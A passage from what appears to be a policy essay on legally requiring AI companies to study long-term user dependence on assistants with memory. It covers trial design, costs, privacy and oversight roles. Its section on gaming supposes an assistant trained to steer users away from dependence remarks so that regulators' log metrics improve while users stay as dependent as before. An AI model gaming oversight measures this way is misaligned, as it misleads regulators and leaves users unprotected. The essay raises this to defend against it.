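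Dropouts can bias the results even if researchers recruit extra people. If participants who grew lonelier while using an assistant with memory tended to leave, memory would look harmless among those who remained. Researchers would therefore need to pay participants to answer the final survey, including those who had stopped using the assistant.

A trial of this size could also miss serious harm to a few people. If 1% of users became dependent without memory and 2% with it, a trial with 1,570 people per group would have, on average, about 16 cases in one group and 31 in the other. It would fail to detect this difference about one time in three. A company could run a much larger trial, since technology companies routinely test features on random groups of users. Kommerskollegium cites an experiment on political mobilisation with 61 million people. It would be difficult to get informed consent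 and honest answers from people at that scale, and those answers are needed because the logs don't record the most important outcomes.

| Method | What it can detect | What it tends to miss | What it could show in Ana's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of harm | Sudden, severe, unusual harm | Slow or common harm | Nothing, because she has no complaint |
| Provider logs | Changes in use and in what people write | Life away from the screen | Longer conversations, but not fewer calls |
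| Panel over several years | Slow changes and their order | Causes that researchers did not ask about | Whether her calls fell before or after her use rose |
| Randomised trial of memory | The average effect of memory | Rare harm, and effects that do not depend on memory | Whether memory reduces contact with friends on average |

### The argument for a legal duty

Anyone who wants to make companies pay for such studies has to defend four claims: that long use could plausibly do serious harm, that companies will not measure that harm properly unless they are required to, that the measurements would be good enough to act on, and that monitoring would not do more harm than it prevents.

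The evidence behind the first claim is limited, so critics can fairly ask why a company should pay to investigate a harm that may not exist.

A small average effect can hide a larger one among the people worst affected. Suppose that scores on a dependence scale follow a bell curve and that 1% of users score above the threshold for dependence. If memory raised everyone's score by 0.1 standard deviations, about 1.3% would be above the threshold. For a service with 100 million users, that would be about 300,000 more people. Nobody knows whether memory has such an effect, but if it does, the studies done so far would probably have missed it.

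The cost is also modest for a large company. At the £12 an hour that the UK trial paid, four 15-minute surveys a year for 5,240 people would cost about £63,000 in payments. Staff and software would cost several times more, but the total would still be trivial for OpenAI. It might not be trivial for a small company, but exempting small companies would have the same drawback as the exemption in the KIDS Act. A better solution would be a shared study, with each company paying in proportion to its users. Lawmakers could also set an end date for the duty, and let it expire if several good studies had ruled out all but negligible effects.

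Some companies already publish figures on attachment and dependence, which counts against the second claim, but they are not obliged to continue if the figures get worse. The fines under Article 5 also give companies a reason not to look for these effects. A duty on all companies to measure and publish them would address both problems. Lawmakers could add that deciding to run a study is not evidence of a breach, much as the Commission does for incident reports.

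### Gaming and product changes

A company that has to report a number will try to improve it, and can often do so without helping anyone. If regulators counted how often users told an assistant that they needed it, developers could train the assistant to steer people away from such remarks. The detector would find fewer signs of dependence, but people like Ana, who never make such remarks, would be as dependent as before.

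This objection is strong against a single measure taken from logs but weaker against a survey panel. A company cannot easily train a model to make people report more phone calls with friends unless they actually make more. Researchers could also use several measures, keep some secret until after the study, and change the wording of the questions from year to year. If logs showed a sharp improvement that the surveys did not, regulators would have reason to suspect gaming.

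Unlike a drug in a clinical trial, an AI product may also change before the study finishes. During a year-long trial, a company might replace the model twice and redesign the product's memory, so the results would describe a product that no longer existed.

Many questions about long-term effects will still matter after a model is replaced, such as whether an assistant that remembers its users leads them to see their friends less. Researchers could record which version each person used and recruit a new group every three months, so that each version would be used both by people new to the assistant and by people who had used it for a year. This would give them early results on each new version and long-term results on the general design. The long-term results would be useless for a feature that a company withdrew after two months.

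### Reading intimate conversations

Privacy is the hardest problem. Detecting dependence from logs means processing conversations in which people discuss their marriages, illnesses and fears. Automated classifiers like those in OpenAI's study avoid the need for a human to read these conversations, but they create new information about the people in them. A label such as "probably dependent", which would be wrong for 49,500 people in the example above, would almost certainly be personal data after *Nowak* and might count as health data.

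Companies would also have commercial reasons to use such a label, because a list of the people who find it hardest to stop using a product would be valuable to anyone selling subscriptions or advertising. According to Olaizola Rosenblat, OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT across 31 markets on 24 August 2026, tailored to the topic of the conversation. If Ana knew that software was scoring her every evening, she might stop confiding in the assistant. She would then lose whatever comfort it gives her, and the score would become less accurate.

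These are good reasons not to require companies to scan every conversation for dependence, but much weaker reasons not to monitor long-term effects, because a panel or a trial doesn't need the conversations. Researchers need only survey answers and perhaps weekly hours of use, which participants can agree to provide. Volunteers may differ from other users, and the people with the most to hide may be the least willing to join. This would make the results less representative, but that is acceptable if it avoids inspecting the private life of everyone who uses the product.

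If a company analyses conversations to estimate a total, it could take a random sample, count the flagged users and delete the individual labels. It then couldn't offer those users help, but with this detector about 85% of such offers would go to people who were not dependent. A reminder that anyone could switch on, showing how many hours they had spent that week, would reach more dependent users without labelling anyone. Acute danger, such as a threat of suicide, is different because a delay could be fatal and the sign is often explicit.

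### Who could run it

The existing duties rely heavily on companies to judge themselves. An auditor under the DSA can find that a company skipped a step, but even the auditor will have trouble showing that users are lonelier if the company never asked them.

| Who | Main advantage | Main weakness | Most suitable task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers | They hold the logs and can assign memory at random | They earn money from use and would rather publish good news | Assigning memory and supplying data on use |
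| Regulators | They can compel companies and compare products | They may lack skilled staff, and users may not trust a state with data on their moods | Setting the outcomes and publishing the results |
| Independent researchers | They have no product to defend and know how to run surveys | They depend on companies for data and on others for money | Surveying participants and analysing the results |

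Independent researchers, AI providers and regulators could not do all of this monitoring well alone. Researchers could follow a panel of users over time without any company's help, but they could not switch memory on and off inside ChatGPT. A provider could run the whole trial in-house, but few outsiders would believe a finding of no harm. A regulator running everything itself would have to hold thousands of citizens' survey answers about loneliness, which would worry people even in countries with strong privacy laws.

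It would be better to divide the work among the regulator, the provider and the researchers. The regulator would choose the outcomes and approve a plan before the trial began, so that nobody could drop an awkward result afterwards. The provider would assign the memory feature to users and send the researchers data on hours of use, but would not see the survey answers. The researchers would publish the findings whatever they were. A levy on providers would pay for the work, so that no company could choose or dismiss the team studying its product.

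Existing law provides only parts of this arrangement. If the Commission adopts the wider reading of ChatGPT's designation, vetted researchers could request data on use and compare it with their own surveys. They could not make OpenAI assign memory to users at random, because the DSA gives them access to data but no right to run experiments on the service. The proposed EU KIDS Act would require many chatbot providers to monitor risks to minors after release, but it does not specify how. For a trial with adults, researchers would need a willing company or a new law requiring companies to take part.
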